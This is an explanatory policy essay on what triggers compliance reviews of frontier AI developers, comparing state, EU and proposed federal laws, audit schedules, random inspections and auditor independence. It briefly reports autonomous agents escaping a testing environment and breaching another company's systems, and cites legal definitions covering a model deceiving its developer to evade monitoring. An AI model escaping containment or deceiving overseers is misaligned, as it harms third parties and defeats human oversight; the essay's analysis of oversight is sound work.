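# Starting compliance reviews of AI developers by schedule, complaint or petition

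## What a compliance review is and what can start one

A compliance review of an AI developer checks whether the developer did what a law or its own published policy requires. Someone outside the developer's management, such as an auditor or a regulator's staff, carries it out. Banks and nuclear plants already undergo similar checks, but they are new for the companies that build the most capable AI models, as are most of the rules those companies have to follow.

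A review's trigger is whatever starts it. A law can schedule regular reviews, which happen whether or not anyone suspects a breach, or it can make them depend on complaints or formal petitions. It can also station examiners inside the company, which makes review effectively continuous.

### What developers have to comply with

AI companies wrote the first rules themselves, in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, mostly catastrophic ones such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had a framework as of May 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks were promises, and a company that broke one faced no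 specific penalty.

California changed that in September 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, from how it defines dangerous capabilities to how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois then passed close copies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the framework duties in New York and California as identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three states.

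The statute names the subjects a framework must cover, and the company decides what to promise about each. A cautious legal department could promise so little that the framework would be hard to break, and a reviewer could then truthfully report full compliance. The company can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a reviewer has to establish which version was in force on the day in question.

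These laws impose some duties on developers regardless of what they promise in their frameworks. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

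All three states define a large developer in the same way. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up funded by investors could therefore train a frontier model but, with revenues below that threshold, would not need a framework under any of these laws. It would still have to publish a shorter transparency report and report incidents. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions are still appropriate.

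Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's duties depend instead on the kind of model it provides. Providers of any general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, among other things. Providers of the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows these providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, so there too a reviewer may end up holding a company to a document outside the statute.

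### Compliance, adequacy and testing the model

If a company's framework commits it to a quarterly review of its threat model (its working list of what could go wrong), a compliance review checks whether the year's four reviews took place. An adequacy review checks whether four a year is enough, or whether the list has the right threats on it. In a model evaluation, testers give the model tasks to see what it can do, such as whether it can offer expert help with a pathogen, and don't assess the framework. Homewood and colleagues, whose mock checklist includes the quarterly review, exclude both adequacy reviews and audits of AI systems from their definition of a compliance review.

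A compliance review cannot show whether a developer's models are safe. A developer may keep every promise and still release a dangerous model because the promises were weak, or skip a promised meeting and release a harmless one. People who hear that a company "passed its audit" may still take this to mean that its models are safe.

The reviewer begins by pulling the commitments out of the framework, and many of them are vague. One of the examples in Homewood and colleagues is a promise to seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities. How much feedback, and from whom? They describe several ways of turning such a sentence into something a reviewer can score:

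- The reviewer can grade the commitment as it stands, pass or fail. This is cheap and easy to read but leaves a lot to interpretation.
- The company can first break each objective into controls, which are concrete measures that are either in place or not. If the objective is to keep the argument for a model's safety accurate after release, one control might be that two named employees watch over it. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.
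- The reviewer can rate each process on a scale of maturity, from improvised to optimised, against a target level.

Homewood and colleagues seem right that the maturity scale probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, since compliance requires meeting only one level.

The evidence matters as much as the scoring. An organisation chart can show that a safety committee exists, and interviews can show that it met. To find out whether the safeguards it ordered are running, a reviewer needs technical access, for instance to monitoring systems or code. Deeper access makes the findings more reliable but exposes more of the company's secrets.

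Under European law, testing a model can be part of a compliance review. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model to assess its provider's compliance if the information the office has gathered is insufficient, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

An audit is a formal compliance review, done by an independent reviewer, that ends in a written opinion, though usage varies. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for voluntary standards and "audit" for legal obligations. Illinois's audits do not fit that distinction very well, because they will check whether a company meets its legal duty to follow a policy it wrote for itself.

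### What can start a review

There are seven triggers to keep apart.

- A scheduled review happens at a set interval, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Illinois will require an independent audit every year.
- An event-triggered review follows a defined event, usually a model release or a serious incident. A framework might call for an outside check before each major launch.
- A complaint is a report of a suspected breach to a regulator, who may or may not have to act on it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission that the model's provider withheld required documentation.
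- A petition is a formal request by a third party that a regulator open a review, under a rule about how the regulator must answer. A statute could let a university laboratory file one and give the regulator 60 days to open a review or publish its reasons for refusing.
- An own-initiative investigation starts because the regulator decides to start it. An official reads a transparency report, notices that a promised test is missing, and asks for the records.
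- A random draw selects a developer by lot. A regulator might pull one name from the list of covered companies each quarter.
- Permanent presence needs no further trigger after the first day. Bank supervisors keep resident examiners in the largest banks, where they work continuously.

Complaints and petitions look alike to the sender, but a regulator must answer a petition and can often ignore a complaint.

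Homewood and colleagues give a shorter list of timings: ad hoc, time-based and event-based. They discuss reviews that companies commission voluntarily, as Anthropic and G42 had committed to do by 2025, so outsiders cannot start one. By "ad hoc" they mean that the company chooses when the review happens, and it may choose a time that makes it look good.

An incident report is also different from a compliance review. The California Legislature said the state's Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers and "may" review those from the public, and New York and Illinois use the same verbs. But an official who reads about an incident has not yet checked whether the developer followed its framework. The public channel takes only reports of critical safety incidents. Someone who suspects that a developer skipped a promised evaluation has no form to fill in and would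 have to write to the attorney general, with no assurance that a review would follow. Employees with safety duties have a separate, protected route.

### Who starts it, who carries it out, who pays

Arguments about triggers often run together three separate matters: who may start a review, who must carry it out, and who pays.

In Illinois, an independent third party audits the developer on a schedule. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids it to make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Under the European complaints procedure, a company that builds on a model may ask the Commission to act. The Commission conducts any investigation itself and may appoint independent experts for evaluations.

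Other combinations are possible. A state could keep yearly audits but appoint the auditor itself and bill developers. This would respond to a common worry that auditors will go easy on the client who pays them, which concerns who pays, and perhaps who chooses the auditor, rather than the yearly schedule. New York and Illinois already have part of the billing system this would need, since both charge large frontier developers a pro rata share of what it costs the state to administer the law. California's act contains no such charge. Similarly, a regulator that receives a well-founded complaint could send its own staff or, if the law allowed it, order the developer to hire an auditor.

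### The main regimes compared

The state laws' reporting duties turn on the term "critical safety incident", which the three legislatures define in nearly the same words. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage
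- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Every item on that list except deception requires that someone has already been harmed, so most near misses fall outside it. If a review could start only after an incident defined this way, it might not start for a very long time.

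The reporting deadlines differ in length and starting point. California gives developers 15 days from discovering the incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one did. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer reasonably believes an incident occurred. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three require a report within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and Article 55 sets no number of days.

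California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the duties for systemic-risk models apply from 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but the AI Office's power to evaluate models applies from 2 August 2026, according to the same site's *Article 92*. For the year in between, the AI Office could not use that power to check whether providers were meeting their duties.

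Illinois needs more care, because law firms describe its dates differently. They agree that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. But Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has "many substantive compliance obligations" starting in 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says this only of "certain obligations", the audit among them. The text of the statute settles the matter. The Illinois General Assembly attached a 2028 date to two duties:

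- The duty to write, publish and comply with a framework begins on 1 January 2028.
- The yearly audit begins on the same day, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The duty to file a disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, expressly begins on 1 January 2027. Transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries, the ban on false statements and the whistleblower rules have no later start date, so they take effect with the act. The policy and the check on it are not required until 2028. The delay is probably harmless for the policy, because California has required large frontier developers to have a framework since January 2026.

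| Regime | What can start a review | Incident-reporting deadline | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attorney General's own decision, possibly after an incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Attorney General's own decision, possibly after an incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure filings | 1 January 2027 |
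| Illinois SB 315 | Date (yearly audit); Attorney General's own decision, possibly after an incident report | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure filings | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Office's own initiative; complaint from a company building on the model; alert from the scientific panel | "Without undue delay" (models with systemic risk) | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties 2 August 2025; power to evaluate models 2 August 2026 |

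The scientific panel in the last row is a group of experts that can warn the AI Office about a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Commission "may" use its powers after such a warning, so the panel can prompt a review but not compel one.

Of the four regimes, only Illinois guarantees that a compliance review will take place. None of the four lets outsiders petition for a review in the sense above, selects developers at random or places resident examiners inside companies. Developers must publish a report when they release a model and file one after an incident, but neither event requires anyone to check their compliance. Private lawsuits do not fill this gap. New York and Illinois expressly create no private right to sue over violations, and in California only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty.

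### Where the positions part

Whether Illinois is right to require scheduled reviews depends first on what outsiders can see. They can read a developer's framework and its transparency reports, minus whatever the developer redacts to protect trade secrets or security. They cannot use public-records laws to get incident reports or the summaries of internal-use risk, because all three states exempt them. Homewood and colleagues add that many insiders lack information too, including board members and employees on unrelated projects. Complaints and petitions could prompt many of the necessary reviews if published documents are enough to reveal most breaches. But if most breaches show only in internal records, someone has to inspect those records without waiting for an accusation.

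People also disagree about who should carry the burden of getting a suspected breach examined, which includes time, expertise, money and personal risk. A complaint system leaves much of that burden with whoever noticed the problem. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), for example, requires complainants to give their names and a reasoned case. A schedule shifts most of the burden to the developer and its auditor, even in years when nothing is wrong.

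The number of developers also affects whether a regulator needs to wait for complaints. A city with ten thousand restaurants cannot watch every kitchen, so its inspectors rely partly on tips and samples. A regulator with a handful of companies to cover may be able to examine all of them. The state laws do not specify how many companies meet their thresholds, but New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. If those lists are short, lack of capacity becomes a much weaker reason to wait for complaints. Each company on a short list would also pay a larger share of the state's costs.

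## The case for reviews on a fixed schedule

Supporters favor scheduled reviews mainly because a company doesn't have to do anything wrong to be reviewed. The sponsor of the Illinois law says in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that it puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the yearly audit as a shift from companies reporting on their own compliance to outsiders verifying it.

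### Nobody has to accuse anyone

Suppose an engineer notices that her team has stopped running a test the company promised in its safety framework. If reviews depend on complaints, she has to decide whether one skipped test justifies writing to the attorney general and possibly losing her job. Under annual reviews, an auditor asks to see the test results and she only has to answer truthfully, which is much less to expect of someone.

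There is some evidence from other industries that employees do answer reviewers' questions. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about compliance problems they had kept from senior management, and in which people improved their work because they expected an audit. They also warn that staff may censor themselves when a reviewer is reading their messages, so an auditor can't assume there are no problems just because the messages don't mention any.

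A yearly audit also covers breaches that nobody outside the company has reason to suspect. A skipped test has no victim to complain, and the transparency report may read the same whether or not the test was run. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publishing more would not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

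Rules that require a review only after an incident can miss even a serious failure. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no duty to report the breach because it did not meet California's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed beforehand, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. A yearly compliance audit might not have prevented the breach, but a statute would have set the auditor's questions and right of access in advance, instead of leaving OpenAI to negotiate them after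 the breach.

Scheduled reviews also carry less stigma. When reviews start only on suspicion, opening one attracts attention. Investors ask about it, the company has a reason to fight it, and a cautious regulator may hesitate to begin. A scheduled review, like a routine audit of a company's accounts, doesn't imply wrongdoing. A schedule also makes it harder for a regulator to single out a company it dislikes, because every company above the threshold goes through the same review.

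Equal treatment is useful to the developers themselves. Homewood and colleagues point out that some of them, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by reference to what their competitors have released. A company with a framework like that would like to know whether its competitors are keeping their own promises, and it won't find out if developers are reviewed one at a time, whenever someone complains.

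A fixed schedule removes the stigma of being reviewed, but a bad report is still stigmatizing, especially if the company has to publish it. The schedule treats developers equally only in the sense that all of them have an audit. Since each company writes its own framework, two companies can get clean reports while taking very different levels of care.

### How often is often enough?

Illinois chose a one-year interval, as did Homewood and colleagues when they compared the options for companies that commission reviews voluntarily. Ad hoc reviews fit around a company's workload, but the gaps between them can grow long, and outsiders can't count on there being another one. A set interval fixes both problems, but it also lets staff know when to be on their best behaviour, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior". Tying reviews to events such as launches makes this useful, because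 staff who tidy up for a reviewer then do so just before a launch, when it matters most. Companies will probably resist event-based reviews, though, since a review can delay a release, and a company with many models could be under review most of the time. Problems could also build up unseen in periods with no triggering event.

Homewood and colleagues sketch a minimalist, a "more ambitious" and a comprehensive version of each design choice. The comprehensive version asks more of the company than the "more ambitious" one on everything except timing, since both call for a review every 12 months. They note that annual reviews are standard in many industries and that the benefits of more frequent ones may not outweigh the extra cost. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they made it for companies that can decline to be reviewed. A legislature can make reviews mandatory, so it might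 reasonably choose a shorter interval.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) are less comfortable with yearly reviews. Internal auditors work for the company and report to its board, unlike outside reviewers, but they also have to decide how often to review. Their professional guidance is to audit high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every two to three years. Gomez and colleagues doubt that this schedule suits a company whose risks change within months. They cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days, which would put three releases between annual audits. They also point to Anthropic's accounts of how attackers used its models. In August 2025 humans were still closely directing the operations, and by November the company was reporting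 a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

They propose varying the interval between reviews according to the subject, and Brundage and colleagues reach much the same view. Both papers keep a yearly review for things that change slowly.

| What the auditor examines | Brundage and colleagues | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who can approve a release | Deep review once or twice a year | Yearly |
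| Security and other infrastructure | Deep review once or twice a year | Yearly if stable; every three or six months for the fastest-moving controls |
| Models, releases and incidents | Review when the event happens | Every three or six months where risk is highest; a rapid review of six to eight weeks after a shock |
| Day-to-day behaviour of the deployed system | Continuous automated monitoring | Continuous auditing as a supplement |

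Brundage and colleagues add that an audit's conclusions should expire. An auditor who certifies a model would state which version and safeguards the certificate depends on, and the certificate would lapse or be downgraded if those changed. Otherwise a customer in November might rely on a January finding about a system that no longer exists.

Gomez and colleagues argue against auditing everything every three months because a formal audit takes weeks of interviews, document requests and follow-up, much of it involving the same people who do the safety work. They found few documented cases of such frequent audits, even in high-risk industries. These seem good reasons to reserve short intervals for a few subjects, but weaker reasons to audit the others only once a year, because a company could keep its records in a form that makes each audit quicker.

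Compliance with a framework is mostly about procedures that change slowly, such as whether the safety committee met, whether the right person signed off on the release, and whether the company ran the tests it promised. A yearly review can cover these procedures for all three of the year's releases at once, though it would be a poor way to find out what the newest model can do.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

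The developer begins by hiring an auditor. The state does not license AI auditors or keep an approved list, so the developer decides whether a candidate has the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois law requires. That includes experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm that regularly brings in specialists could probably qualify. The developer must retain an auditor every year, but the law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

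The independence rules ban financial interests and pay that depends on the result. They also require the auditor to describe in its report how it manages conflicts of interest and to list any that its staff have. An auditor with a conflict can apparently still do the work if it discloses the conflict. The rules do not limit how many years the same firm can stay, require a cooling-off period for people who move between the developer and the auditor, or expressly ban the auditor from selling the developer other services.

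The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to computer systems. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, but the word "materials" does not easily cover interviews.

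The audit covers only Section 10 of the statute, which includes the duty to comply with the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. A developer could therefore conceal an incident, retaliate against the employee who objected, and still receive a clean audit report, unless the framework included commitments on those points.

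The auditor then writes a report, which must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and their conflicts of interest
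- the methods used and the kinds of information examined
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor considerable discretion. One missed meeting probably won't count, but a missed test before a major release surely should, although there is no precedent yet.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Those officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it safely can. The legislature nonetheless exempted unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so it evidently expected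 officials to obtain some. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

A bad report carries no automatic penalty. The Attorney General would have to sue the developer for the breach that the auditor found. Skipping the audit is a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a light audit lasting weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one lasting many months $1 million or more. The maximum first penalty is thus about the price of a thorough audit. Bad publicity would probably deter a large company more than the fine, since a developer counts as "large" at $500 million in yearly revenue, and $3 million is only 0.6% of that.

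A compliance review needs the more expensive kind of audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors who do the light version take most of the company's statements at face value and cannot detect gaps between its documents and its practice. A compliance audit is mainly meant to find those gaps. Illinois leaves the depth of the audit to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for AI companies.

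### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

The nearest large-scale precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As in Illinois, the company hires and pays the auditor, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

The European rules on independence are stricter, however. An auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before it, must promise not to sell any in the year after, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and gives an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or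 why it won't. Illinois requires recommendations but does not require a response to them.

The first round of reports came out in late 2024, and many platforms received a negative overall opinion. Failing a single duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so these results are less damning than they sound. But they show that auditors will sometimes state in writing that the company that chose and paid them broke the law.

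The audits were weaker where the law was vague. When a duty depended on a word such as "timely", some auditors relied on benchmarks that the platform had supplied. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, which left gaps where readers would most have wanted an answer. Reliance on company benchmarks is likely to be a worse problem in audits of AI developers, because developers write their own frameworks as well as any benchmarks for measuring compliance with them.

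### The proposed federal act

The United States may get a national version through the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. In September the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

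The bill has two tiers. A developer counts as a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit closely modelled on Illinois's. Because the revenue threshold is so low, the audit would cover some investor-funded start-ups whose revenues are below the states' $500 million threshold.

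The federal audit would be narrower than the Illinois one, since it covers only compliance with the framework. But it would give the auditor broader access, with "timely access" to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. The penalties would also be much larger. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that went 30 days without a required audit could owe $30 million.

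A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same 36 months, would need a second kind of review in addition to the audit. It would have to retain an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether its framework and safeguards are *adequate*, which a compliance audit does not assess. The assessors would choose how often to report, but at least every six months, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time.

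Even for these companies, the bill adds to the fixed schedule by letting the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the assessors would have seven days to file a supplementary report. To notice such information, they would have to monitor the company between reports, which is a step towards having resident examiners.

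Scott Franklin, one of the federal bill's sponsors, defends it as covering only a "handful of companies" and sparing the rest, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Illinois can let a developer satisfy its state law by complying with a federal one, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

### Can a developer game the calendar?

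If a company knows when the inspector is coming, it can behave well that week. How much this matters depends on what the inspector can see.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to monitor a model for misuse, but the developer switches the monitoring off for two months to save money. An inspector visits once a year, on a known date, and can see only whether the monitoring is running that day. If the breach starts at a random time, the chance that the visit falls within it is 1 in 6. If the developer starts the breach the day after the inspector leaves, the chance is zero.

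Now suppose the visits are random and average one a year. On any given day a visit is equally likely, however recently the last one took place. The chance of no visit during a period of *t* years is then e^(−*t*), so the chance of at least one visit during a two-month breach is

1 − e^(−1/6) ≈ 0.154,

or about 15%. This is slightly below 1/6 because two visits will occasionally land in the same breach, and the second is wasted. But the developer can do nothing to reduce it. Compared with a fixed date, random visits give up about one percentage point against a careless developer and gain 15 against a calculating one.

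If the inspector visited on one random day in each calendar year, a developer inspected in March would know it was safe until January. To remove that safe period, the inspector must sometimes return the following week and sometimes stay away for a long time. At an average of one visit a year, about 37% of years would have no visit and about 26% would have two or more. A legislature that wants to promise the public a check every year therefore can't rely on purely random visits.

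Reading records raises the chance of finding a breach much more than random timing does. Suppose the company's staff must log a review of suspicious activity every week. A two-month breach leaves about nine of the 52 entries missing. An auditor who checks one random week has a 17% chance of finding a missing entry, no better than the inspector who visits once. An auditor who checks ten random weeks has an 88% chance, and one who checks all 52 will certainly find the gap if staff haven't falsified the log. These chances are the same whenever in the year the breach took place.

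| Method | Breach starts at random | Developer picks the start date |
|---|---|---|
| One visit a year on a known date | 17% | 0% |
| Random visits, averaging one a year | 15% | 15% |
| Yearly audit, ten weekly entries checked | 88% | 88% |
| Yearly audit, all entries checked | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows assume that the log is honest, but a developer that can no longer game the date may try to game the log. In Illinois a materially misleading statement about compliance with the framework is a violation in itself, so a forged log that the company relied on could add a second offence to the first. A forged log may be hard to detect, since even the many-month audits that Brundage and colleagues describe assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

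Deeper access would help auditors detect some kinds of deception. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and tested whether they could tell when a developer had passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive, and extra queries or computing power mattered less. The models in that experiment were 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not apply to a frontier model. But it suggests that an auditor who receives only the developer's printouts will miss such substitutions.

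A yearly audit of records also finds breaches late. If the developer starts its two-month breach the day after an audit, the breach will have been over for ten months by the next one. Finding it then may deter the company from doing it again, but it is too late to stop an attacker who misused the model during the breach.

The Illinois audit probably covers the whole year, since the auditor reports on whether the developer "has substantially complied", but the Illinois General Assembly did not define the period. It also did not require developers to create or keep the everyday records that would reveal a lapse. The retention rules apply to audit reports and to information redacted from published documents. A developer that keeps sparse records will be harder to audit, but it breaks no rule unless its own framework promises better records.

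*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) presents a general economic model of when a regulator should pay to inspect a firm whose quality depends on effort that only the firm can see. If the regulator mainly wants information, predictable reviews are best, because the regulator learns little from inspecting again soon after a review and more as its knowledge goes out of date. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, random inspections are best, because a firm that has just had its review would otherwise relax. When both aims matter, the best policy can combine predictable and random inspections.

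Ball and Knoepfle get a related result in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, using a different model in which an employee works on a long project that can end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. They find that periodic inspections are best when effort mostly produces breakthroughs, and random ones when effort mostly prevents breakdowns. Effort spent complying with a safety framework mostly prevents breakdowns, so their result counts against relying on known dates alone.

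In the model of Varas and colleagues, an inspection reveals what the firm is like on that day, but an auditor who can read a year of honest records depends much less on surprise. The case for random checks is therefore strongest for commitments whose fulfilment leaves few reliable records, such as having guards challenge strangers in the server room. A law could set the due date for the audit report and let the auditor choose inspection days without notice. Illinois neither requires nor forbids this, although a developer's security rules for visitors could easily alert it to an inspection in advance.

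### When the developer picks and pays the auditor

A more basic worry about the Illinois model is that an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to please the client.

The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required many industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator over two years and 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the existing system. For the others they changed several things at once:

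- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Other technicians visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was about 59%. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system.

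Gujarat's old system of annual, independent, third-party audits looked on paper much like the one Illinois has adopted. The schedule guaranteed that the audits took place, but most of what the auditors reported about particulates was still wrong. The Illinois ban on outcome-dependent pay probably wouldn't have helped much if the auditors were swayed by the prospect of losing the client.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. Audits in Illinois may be more reliable, because a frontier developer's auditor may be a large firm with a reputation to lose, and journalists and rivals will read its public report. The negative opinions on European platforms suggest that these pressures have some effect. But AI audits are also harder to check. A second technician can measure the same chimney within days and compare the numbers, whereas repeating a judgement about whether a company "substantially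 complied" with a vague promise takes far longer, and two honest auditors might disagree.

The remedies don't all transfer equally well either. Random assignment works when there are hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. With only a few developers, and perhaps not many more firms competent to audit them, a random draw would keep picking the same firms, some of which would have conflicts of interest. Paying auditors from a central pool is easier, since Illinois could add audit fees to the administrative charge that large developers already pay. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay only for their two highest levels of assurance, neither of which they consider practical yet. The Gujarat results suggest introducing central payment sooner, although the researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from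 the way auditors were paid.

The repeat checks in the U.S. House of Representatives bill may be the most useful part to copy, and Illinois has nothing like them. Very large developers would still choose and pay their own assessors, but the Commerce Department could order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the assessor had flagged the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The risk of losing a licence gives assessors a reason not to be too lenient. The bill does not extend either provision to the annual compliance audit, where the auditor needs no licence and nobody has to check the work.

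## The case for reviews started by complaints and petitions

A developer pays for its yearly audit even when nothing has gone wrong, and the auditor has to search the whole company for breaches that may not exist. If people outside the company can tell a regulator where to look, the regulator could wait to hear from them and spend its time on the cases they report.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

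The usual names for these two approaches come from political science. In the early 1980s, critics complained that the US Congress neglected its duty to check whether federal agencies were following its laws. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that the critics were looking only for "police patrol" oversight, in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. Congress preferred "fire alarm" oversight, which gave citizens and interest groups ways to look into what agencies were doing, object to it, and ask the agency, a court or Congress itself for a remedy.

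McCubbins and Schwartz thought this was sensible rather than lazy. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that bothers nobody, and because it only takes a sample, it misses some conduct that does. People who depend on an agency's decisions watch those decisions anyway, at their own expense. Complaints also help when a law is vague, because they show legislators which possible breaches matter to someone. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) adds that the prospect of an alarm may deter an agency from straying.

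Part of the argument applies only to politicians, who can win votes by fixing a constituent's complaint but get little credit for a patrol that finds nothing. The rest applies to anyone who has to supervise more than they can watch, provided that somebody outside notices the breach and has the means to report it, and that the overseer responds.

A farmer whose subsidy stops arriving notices at once, has a trade association with lawyers, and can call a member of Congress who has an electoral reason to help. When an AI company skips a safety test, nobody misses a payment that would alert them to it. The businesses that build products on a developer's models are probably the outsiders with the best view of its conduct, but they mostly see the paperwork that the developer owes them.

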